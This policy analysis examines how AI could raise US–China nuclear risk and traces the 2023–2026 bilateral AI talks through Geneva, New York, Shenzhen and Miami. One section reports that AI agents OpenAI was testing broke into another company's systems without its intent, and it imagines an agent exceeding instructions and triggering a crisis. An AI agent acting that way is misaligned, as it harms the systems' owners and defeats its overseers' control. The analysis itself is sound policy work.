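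It also applies to submarines that are hard to find today, and China's may not be. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's current missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones. Stefanick is less sure that the United States could find them, and quotes a retired US naval intelligence officer who doubted it could do so reliably once a crisis had begun. Either way, the main threat to China's submarines is the American attack submarine, which worried Beijing long before anyone used AI to analyze sonar.

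On land, the difficulty is watching a huge area continuously. Fetter and Sankaran point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) that satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, but has been very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites would cost up to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could image a given place only 20–40% of the time. MacDonald calculated in an MIT doctoral thesis (2021) that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

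However, cost is becoming a weaker defence. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as one of the 2007 designs would have. Matching the 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10–21 billion to build. Such a network would need AI because no staff could examine all the images.

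Concealment is a better reason for doubt. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even in the sharpest satellite image, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real ones. Armies can also deploy cheap decoy transmitters, and generative AI could make the fake signals more convincing. An army may keep its best deception methods hidden until wartime, so the attacker could not train or test its software against them. MacDonald likewise found that cheap or existing countermeasures would defeat radar tracking.

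AI could make it easier to detect when a state is about to disperse its missiles. Launchers leaving a garrison and submarines preparing to sail are visible from space. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state that sees such preparations and believes war is imminent may be tempted to strike before the weapons disperse. China is particularly vulnerable to such a strike because much of its mobile force would have to disperse from known bases.

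The CSIS analysis suggests that China has reason to worry even without better AI. It uses a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American nuclear first strike in 2035. No more than two or three missiles in silos would survive unless China launched them on warning. Even if the mobile force were on high alert, at most 22 launchers would remain, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

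But 30 warheads could still devastate American cities, and the attack would be much harder to carry out than to model. CSIS notes that the United States would have to keep part of its arsenal in reserve against Russia and could not count on controlling the air over China. Israel had far better conditions in its 2025 war with Iran, including years of infiltration and drones smuggled into the country, yet by its own count it destroyed only a third of Iran's missile launchers.

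Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could change this by letting one country develop new ways to find and destroy weapons much faster than its rivals could respond. This is the best challenge to Stefanick and Sanchez, because AI is already speeding up research, which makes forecasts over decades less reliable. But faster research does not make the ocean less noisy, and the leading country would still have to build and deploy its sensors, probably in full view, while its rival bought decoys.

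The weakest step in this sequence is therefore the claim that better AI would actually leave China's nuclear force unable to survive an attack. But the danger remains even if that claim is wrong, because Chinese leaders who mistakenly believed that the United States could find their missiles would have the same reasons to put them on hair-trigger alert.

### Attacks on systems that serve both kinds of force

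Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. The same satellite may carry orders to aircraft carriers and missile submarines, and the same radar may guide missile defences and warn of nuclear attack. Analysts call this entanglement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017) also uses the word for missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

The sequence would begin in a conventional war. One side attacks a satellite, radar or command post because it is helping the enemy's conventional forces, but the enemy's nuclear forces also rely on it. The enemy loses part of its nuclear warning or communications and cannot tell whether the attacker intended this. Its leaders fear that a nuclear strike will follow, and threaten or use nuclear weapons while they still can. This is one form of inadvertent escalation, in which actions make a conflict more severe without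 being meant to.

In an example from the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences keep intercepting them. Russia might then attack the US early-warning system to let more missiles through. Washington could conclude that Russia was preparing a limited nuclear strike on the United States and wanted to get it past the defences. China could give the same impression by attacking American warning satellites in a war over Taiwan.

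AI would increase the number and speed of such attacks. Software that helps commanders select hundreds of targets a day leaves less time to check what else a particular radar does. AI hacking tools could also get into more networks. Defenders who discover an intruder in a shared network may not know whether it came to spy, disrupt conventional operations or block nuclear orders. The Pentagon's plan to link nuclear command and control with its other networks could make this harder to tell.

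Scholars disagree about how likely China would be to escalate. In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) examines an American campaign against Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems during a war over Taiwan. She argues that China could reasonably fear that the United States was trying to destroy its nuclear forces, or preparing to, and that limited nuclear use might seem the least bad response.

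According to Leveringhaus (2017) in *Article Review 85*, Talmadge found that the campaign was unlikely to directly threaten China's most important nuclear weapons, its intercontinental missiles, because they were based away from the probable fighting and had backup command links. Talmadge saw a greater risk in what Chinese leaders would believe during a war, when they would have poor intelligence and little trust in American restraint. Leveringhaus finds this part of the argument underdeveloped because the evidence for Chinese beliefs came from scholars and the wider strategic community, and may be a poor guide to the views of the few people who would make the decision.

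Wu (2021), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, considers three ways in which a major conventional war could turn nuclear: China might use its weapons for fear of losing them, a weapon might be launched by accident or without authorization, or one side might strike to limit the damage it expected to suffer. After studying how well China's forces would survive and how its command system works, Wu judges the overall risk to be "extremely low", provided that both sides take precautions and show restraint in their planning and operations.

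The two scholars therefore agree more about the physical threat than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly on whether leaders under attack would recognise that their deterrent was safe. Wu's condition is also the part of the argument that AI makes hardest to rely on, because restraint requires someone to notice that a target has a nuclear role and take it off the list.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement*, Tong Zhao and Li Bin consider the risks real and growing, but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe because of China's policy choices. A reply to Talmadge on the website of the firm Arcanum puts the odds of Talmadge's scenario "somewhere between nil and zero", arguing that the war would be fought at sea and would not open with a massive assault on the mainland. That seems too confident. Talmadge points out in *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, an essay republished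 by the magazine Majalla, that the US Navy would almost certainly hunt Chinese attack submarines and would probably endanger the missile submarines in the process.

This sequence is most likely to stop when leaders have to interpret the damage. They would use nuclear weapons only if they concluded from the loss of a few radars or submarines that their whole deterrent was in danger, and then decided that going nuclear would improve matters. China's buildup since Talmadge wrote makes that conclusion less likely in one way, because many American conventional missiles cannot reach the new silos deep inland. But the buildup also makes it more likely, because a China that relied on launch on warning would have to treat an attack on its warning radars as a possible first move in a nuclear strike.

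Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to replace the few big ones that now handle warning and communications. This could ease part of the problem, because an enemy could destroy a few dozen of the small satellites without cutting off warning or communications, so their loss would cause less panic.

### Autonomous weapons in a Taiwan crisis

Taiwan is the most likely setting for such a war. Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) concludes that nuclear conflict between the two countries is unlikely through 2030, but that a Taiwan crisis would create the sharpest pressure to escalate. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, could make such a crisis develop faster than leaders can follow.

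Suppose China blockades Taiwan and one side has 1,000 armed drones in the area, each classifying 100 aircraft or vessels a day. If the software wrongly identifies one in 10,000 as an attacker, it will make about ten such mistakes a day. Most will do no harm if a person has to approve each shot, but if commanders have let the drones fire in self-defense without approval, any of them could start a war.

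The other side's drones might then return fire automatically. Within minutes both sides could lose dozens of drones, and each government would have evidence that the other had attacked. Commanders who expected the next exchange to be just as fast would have a reason to strike airfields and control stations first. Those strikes would start a conventional war, which would endanger hidden missiles and shared command systems.

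Horowitz and colleagues worry that the need to fight at machine speed will make unintended escalation more likely. They also describe a slower effect, in which a country that falls behind in conventional automation comes to rely more on its nuclear weapons. In the western Pacific, China might do so if American drones made an invasion hopeless, and the United States might if Chinese drones drove its carriers away.

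A battle among drones would still be far from a nuclear crisis. It might kill nobody, and the two governments could investigate before attacking anything more important. Horowitz and colleagues note that military accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. That record is reassuring, but it mostly concerns weapons with crews, and governments may take more risks with expendable machines. It would be easiest to stop the sequence at the beginning, by requiring human approval to fire during a standoff, but the pledge on nuclear decisions does not require this.

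AI is also unlikely to be the main cause of danger over Taiwan. The Open Nuclear Network report identifies the forward deployment of American nuclear weapons in the region as the clearest structural factor raising the risk.

### An AI accident that looks like an attack

In the pathways described so far, armed forces use AI on purpose. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, might also cause a crisis that no government intended. Criminals could be running the agent, or it could exceed the instructions of a company that was only testing it.

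Suppose such an agent breaks into a network used by the Chinese military. Technicians find the intrusion and judge it too skilled for an ordinary criminal, and investigators trace it to computers in the United States. Chinese leaders conclude that Washington ordered it and retaliate against American networks. US officials, who know they ordered nothing, see an unprovoked attack and respond in turn.

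The first step in this scenario has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without OpenAI intending it. Outside investigators took weeks to publish an account of what the agents had done and why, even though the developer and the victim were both private companies with no reason to suspect an act of war. A government investigating a break-in at a military site would get less help from the other side and might have much less time.

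The later steps are far more doubtful. Governments have put up with many damaging cyberattacks without going to war, and they usually take time to decide who was responsible. An intrusion would probably have to reach warning or command systems to raise fears of a nuclear strike, and those systems ought to be among the best protected. The scenario becomes more plausible if the agent breaks in while the two countries are already close to war. Chinese leaders might then see the intrusion as the start of an attack, and an American assurance that a private company's software was to blame would sound like a lie.

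Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommended that the United States and China prepare procedures for communicating about an emergency caused by AI. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Sabotage to stop a rival's lead

A government might also attack deliberately because it feared what a rival's AI would soon be able to do. The best-known argument for planning around this possibility is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people, while the Trump administration uses the word for all AI.

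*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country which built superintelligence alone might be able to dominate every other, perhaps by disarming them. Its rivals would foresee this and act first. They could slow the project with covert cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every leading country's data centres are vulnerable, none could expect to win a reckless race, and each would have reason to hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. It is one of three parts of the paper's strategy, along with strengthening American competitiveness and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

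The argument has some force, because a government that believed Pimpale's warning about disarming strikes would have a strong motive for sabotage even if no one had written a theory of it. If both sides understood this, they might accept limits or inspections they would otherwise refuse. Covert interference that delayed a training run by a month would also be much less dangerous than a war.

However, the nuclear comparison is weak on the most important point. Mutual destruction deters because each side can see a large missile attack and retaliate after it starts, whereas MAIM requires a government to act before the harm occurs, based on an estimate of a rival's progress. Several objections to nuclear analogies in Hatz's review of 43 studies apply here: AI is digital and hard to detect, its development is fast and uncertain, and experts disagree about the risks. A government could easily strike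 a project that was years from success, or miss one that was close to it.

MAIM's threat of sabotage might also fail to deter. Hatz cites a 2022 study by Seth Baum and others suggesting that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such threats, if credible, would discourage the sabotage on which MAIM depends, but a government that doubted them might bomb a data centre and provoke retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts preventive war among the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence, and treats the resulting nuclear instability as a strong reason not to race at all.

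For any of this to lead to nuclear war, a government would have to be sure enough of its rival's progress to attack the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and sure enough of its target to expect the attack to work. Few leaders would be confident of both. The risk would be greatest if covert sabotage had failed and intelligence agencies were reporting that only weeks remained. Hatz also describes a 2025 study by Benjamin Boudreaux and others, who doubt that the major powers will reach a broad AI agreement until they share some idea of what stable competition would look like. Without one, Washington and Beijing could each see its own largest AI project as a precaution and the other's as a reason to attack.

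## The official talks from 2023 to December 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two publicly confirmed sessions on the risks of AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. They planned another for November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. The two countries' presidents have also discussed AI at five summits. The main result under President Joe Biden concerned nuclear weapons. Since the talks resumed under President Donald Trump, officials speaking publicly about them have mostly discussed hacking, AI agents that escape control and the testing of new models.

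### Talks under Biden

The first official meeting was about nuclear weapons rather than AI. On 6 November 2023, Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department, in Washington. Their governments had not held such talks for almost five years. The Americans asked China to be more open about its nuclear buildup and to discuss practical ways of reducing risk, but the meeting produced no agreement on either.

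Nine days later Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, California. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored military contacts that China had cut in 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They did not pledge at the summit to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, though earlier press reports had suggested they would.

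The AI talks took six months to arrange. The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, the foreign ministry official responsible for North America, led the Chinese side. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and they wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

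In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Carnegie Endowment researcher Singer (2026) blames the mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers in some detail, while Beijing sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted to get export controls lifted. The Americans therefore had few counterparts who could discuss how to test a dangerous model. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it refused to ease those controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

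This convincingly explains why Geneva achieved so little. It only partly explains why there was no second round, since governments often meet again after a bad first meeting. Timing probably explains the rest. In July 2024 China suspended the separate arms-control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Biden withdrew from the presidential election the same month, and after that neither side had much reason to work on a process that the next president might drop.

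Biden and Xi made the human-control pledge on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva session with producing that agreement, whereas Singer thinks Geneva failed to deliver meaningful progress. The order of events fits the newsletter's account but doesn't prove it. Geneva may have helped Chinese officials understand what the Americans wanted, but the agreement had to come from the presidents, who reached it without another session of the AI talks.

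No official talks on AI followed for a year and a half. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and tariffs occupied the two governments for most of that year. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the main result was a trade truce. According to aisafetychina, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks between Geneva and the Beijing summit of May 2026.

### How the talks resumed

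Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the eve of the visit, Singer argued that the conversation that had failed in Geneva was now possible. New American models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. China had also begun to invest more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, had run its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic considered the results similar to Anthropic's. Singer recommended that the two governments start by discussing how to test models rather than seek a grand bargain.

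None of this concerned nuclear weapons. Officials had a new reason to talk because AI had become good at hacking, and their statements about the talks since then have mostly been about hacking.

The two governments described the result in Beijing differently. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no subject, date or participants. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside the results on trade and investment, aisafetychina reports. The purpose would be to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Bessent thought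 the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

Some Chinese experts wanted a broader agenda that included nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views aisafetychina summarises, proposed building on the Lima pledge with detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. Sun thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control was unrealistic and that the two countries should agree on red lines instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed such red lines as a subject for cooperation. Neither spoke for the Chinese government, but their proposals suggest that the subject was acceptable in Chinese policy circles in the week of the summit.

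The first session took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, which met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The meeting was a round of trade talks. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, mentions AI in only one sentence at the end.

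Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong described the meeting as the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under that mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The Geneva talks do not count under this description because diplomats ran them as a separate process.

The fullest account of the New York session is *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. It reports that the two teams discussed AI's potential risks and public benefits, agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents, and planned another round before the end of the year. If this is right, the negotiators had settled the main AI results of the Washington summit before Xi arrived.

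### What each government published in September

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. It produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The US and Chinese governments each published their own list of results, and the presidents did not sign a joint text on AI. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), most of which Tulsa Today (2026), a local news site in Oklahoma, reprinted. The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the AI passages from both governments, and its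 wording matches the lists.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
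| AI incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Absent; the text has "AI" throughout |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated talks among the United States, Russia and China | Absent |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Absent | The two armed forces will conclude it as soon as possible |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent |

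The core of the AI agreement is the same in both columns, which is good evidence that the negotiators had settled it in advance. The two governments created an AI Dialogue and promised to set up a line for warnings. Neither text covers who will attend the dialogue, how often it will meet or what counts as an incident.

The American wording, "by November", would allow an exchange in October, or perhaps let the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen count, while the Chinese wording, "in November", points to a meeting in that month. The difference may be only a matter of translation.

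The US government says the two sides agreed on a name for the talks, but the Chinese government's text does not reflect this. Trump later told reporters that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials have kept using "AI" to refer to the same talks.

The omissions about weapons are more important. Beijing left out Trump's call for three-way nuclear arms control, which Washington publicised and China has resisted for years. Washington left out the military memorandum, the only item on either list meant specifically to help the two armed forces communicate in a crisis. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) confirms that Beijing made the memorandum public.

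Neither text repeats the human-control pledge. Summit lists usually cover what is new, so the omission does not mean that either government has abandoned the pledge. But the two governments had just created their first standing body for discussing AI, and they did not publicly assign it the only subject on which they already had a written agreement.

### What it means that the Treasury leads

The American delegation in Geneva came from the National Security Council and the State Department. In 2026 the Treasury has led, seemingly for mostly practical reasons. Bessent already ran the trade talks with He Lifeng, which had continued through eight rounds while other official contacts lapsed. Adding AI to those talks was quicker than building a new process. UDN reports that the two governments also prepared the next AI session within the trade mechanism.

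The Chinese side changed in the same way. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the new AI Dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Diplomats from the ministry had led the Geneva talks. The reply suggests that the ministry no longer runs the talks, although its spokespeople often avoid giving dates for meetings.

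This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He can both speak directly to their presidents, so whatever they agree on is likely to reach the top. The Treasury also has a strong interest in at least one of the risks, which gives Bessent good reason to want a Chinese counterpart who will take his calls. Singer notes that Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and had urged the financial industry to prepare.

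The arrangement is much less suitable for the nuclear question. The Treasury has no part in nuclear command and control. The officials who could explain what software the United States allows in missile warning work at the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and those who would negotiate limits on it work mainly at the State Department. Xinhua named only He, Bessent and Greer as participants in New York. Trade negotiators can agree to warn each other about a runaway AI agent, but they can't easily discuss how a warning officer should treat an AI-written report, and they would have to bring in other departments before promising anything about it.

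The Pentagon has its own contacts with the Chinese military. The Korea Times reports that defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The officials at these meetings are better placed to discuss weapons, but the newspaper does not link either meeting to AI. For now, separate groups of officials discuss AI and military crises, and neither covers the danger that AI might worsen a military crisis.

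Linking the AI Dialogue to trade also exposes it to trade disputes. The current tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the dialogue might collapse too. Another danger is that chips could become part of the bargain, which Singer thinks the United States should refuse now as it did in 2024. A concession on chips seems fairly unlikely while Bessent is in charge. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes him as more hawkish on China than Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who favours selling chips there.

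### Bessent's plan and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a private organisation in New York, Bessent gave the clearest American description so far of the talks' purpose. He said they should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

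Beijing did not publish a matching plan, but a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave an idea of one. It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that the two governments had very little time in September and so meant to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that one problem might be agreeing on how to grade risks, because the governments can't coordinate on "major" risks if they disagree about which are major. Another might be settling which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The commentary also calls for China to take a full part in setting the terms and for other countries to be heard.

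Both plans cover incidents, and a shared scale of risks would help with the model testing that Bessent described. The plans differ on who else should have a say. Only Bessent mentioned human judgment, and neither plan mentions nuclear weapons.

Relations had become more strained by the time the presidents met. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Expectations for the talks were also modest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought Trump's confidence in an American lead made talks easier to approve, but considered anything like an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

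Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump brought up Iran's nuclear programme, oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the new Board of Trade and Chinese purchases of American crops in his opening remarks. Given these other subjects and the time taken by interpreting, they can't have spent more than a small part of the hour on AI.

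The two official lists from the September summit can be compared directly. The November accounts are harder to compare because Beijing released a report of the meeting through Xinhua, while the American account of what the presidents agreed on AI comes from spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent in the following days.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Bessent: the presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
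| Safety risks | Trump: the presidents agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi: the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against them |
| Military use of AI | Included in the agreement, according to Bessent | Absent |
| Nuclear weapons and AI | Absent | Absent |
| Date of the next AI talks | Absent | Absent |

The Chinese column comes from a Xinhua report, published by Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The report presents the lines on AI as something Xi called for and does not include Trump's reply. Bessent made the remark about military decisions to the American broadcaster CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the remark.

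Beijing could accept Bessent's account without contradicting anything Xi said, because if people must always control AI, they must control it in military decisions too. But Beijing has not publicly committed itself to that account, and a general wish to keep AI under control constrains military planners less than a rule about particular decisions would.

The guardrails are even less definite. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. During the APEC summit, according to VOA, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. On 20 November, back at the White House, he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do some guardrails together. He may see no conflict between these last two positions, since he could reject international rules while accepting a private understanding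 with Xi. The White House remarks are still a significant change of tone from September, but they are not yet a policy that officials on either side could carry out. KJZZ reports that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

On the same trip, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin of Russia, and the three agreed to keep discussing ways to reduce nuclear risks. The published accounts of that meeting and of the AI discussions do not link AI to nuclear risks.

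### Whether the November session took place

Between Bessent's speech and the planned session, UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next round of the AI Dialogue for 27 November. Their teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics, partly in person and partly online. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Caixin evidently did not count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen five days earlier as the promised exchange.

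As of 5 December, eight days after the planned date, there appears to be no public confirmation that the session of 27 November happened, and no announcement that the governments cancelled or postponed it. Xinhua reported the New York session within a day, and the commerce ministry discussed it within four days, so the lack of news this time makes a delay somewhat more likely. The date was also awkward for American officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving.

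But the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the session didn't take place. The New York talks drew attention because they were part of a trade round just before a state visit. A video call among mid-level officials could easily pass without a press release, especially if they only compared lists of topics. The White House could also say that it had kept its promise of an exchange "by November" because the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. All that is known is that the two governments scheduled a session and neither has publicly shown that it took place.

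No published description of the planned agenda includes nuclear command and control. The Straits Times lists military use among the risks that concern both countries, along with hacking, biological weapons, mass surveillance and AI agents that escape control, but this was a journalist's account of the stakes rather than an official agenda. Bessent's phrase about human judgment could cover a decision to launch missiles, but it could also mean that a person should be able to switch off a company's AI agent. The second reading fits better with the rest of the speech, which dealt with testing models and reporting incidents.

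Nuclear command and control was therefore probably not a main item for the November session, though officials could have raised it as part of human control. Bessent's later remark about military decisions makes this a little more plausible because, at least in the American account, the presidents had discussed more than commercial AI. The officials best able to discuss nuclear command and control may not have attended the session.

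### The December meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in what would be their fourth meeting of the year. In September both governments said the presidents intended to attend each other's summits, and on 3 December The Korea Times still described the meeting as days away.

Neither government has published an AI agenda for Miami. Most obviously, the presidents could specify some of the joint guardrails, or at least name the officials who will negotiate them. They could also announce results from the November session, if there was one, or set a new date if there was not. They could also take up the military memorandum. The Korea Times reports that the two armed forces were still working to finish it in November, but differing views within the Trump administration had slowed progress.

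Trade is likely to take up much of the time, since the tariff truce expires around the turn of the year. Each of the year's earlier summits added something on AI without requiring either side to change a military system, and another short statement of that kind would be the easiest result to reach in Miami. Putting nuclear command and control on the agenda of the AI Dialogue, and sending defence officials to discuss it, would be a larger step than anything the two governments have announced in 2026.

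## What each government wants and the case against talking

The AI Dialogue leaves out nuclear command and control partly because the subject has little to do with either government's main aims. Washington wants to stay ahead in AI and to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. It also wants nuclear arms talks with China, but pursues them separately. Beijing wants fewer American chip controls, American restraint over Taiwan, and nuclear rules that suit its smaller arsenal. Some American critics think talks between governments with such different aims do more harm than good.

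### What Washington wants

American officials say they can hold talks with China because the United States is ahead in AI. Bessent made this argument around the Beijing summit in May 2026 and called keeping the lead "of utmost importance", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In November he described the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

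The lead depends partly on chips, and the talks have not softened the controls on them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the 16 November rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which runs the AI talks, therefore helped to write new restrictions on China three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

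This need not prevent an agreement about nuclear weapons, since requiring a person to decide on a launch does not slow down any AI company. Bessent said much the same about the understanding he described after Shenzhen, under which no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. However, the word "major" might not cover the drone clashes that could start a war over Taiwan.

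Before the Beijing summit, officials were considering three subjects for the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026): advanced models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by non-state groups using openly available models. In May Bessent spoke mostly about the non-state groups. Fudan's researchers think this emphasis shifted the conversation from military rivalry to a common enemy. The shift probably made it easier to start talking, but it also left out the two countries' armed forces, whose use of AI matters most for nuclear war.

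Trump does not want other countries to write the rules for AI. He has often warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In his APEC speech on 19 November, he rejected "globalist" rules and called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. Xi had called in July for shared international rules and technical standards, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. The two presidents therefore disagree about who should set the rules as well as what they should contain. Bessent has said he wants to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and spread them to other countries,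 which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

Trump said he gave Xi a "denuclearization" proposal in May and got a very positive response, although nobody committed to anything. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that the Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. In April, a State Department official had said that the United States had given China, Russia and the other recognised nuclear powers detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told Davenport's magazine, Arms Control Today, that they could not confirm that a written proposal existed. If one does, it starts with transparency, which China has long resisted.

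### What Beijing wants

China's position on nuclear arms has changed little, even as its arsenal has grown. In its November 2025 white paper, China says the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm, to be followed by gradual reductions that leave every country as secure as before, according to Arms Control Today's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. China also asks the five recognised nuclear powers to agree on no first use. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* says Beijing has long used the demand for American and Russian cuts to avoid serious negotiations, and quotes the Pentagon's view that China shows "no appetite" for such negotiations.

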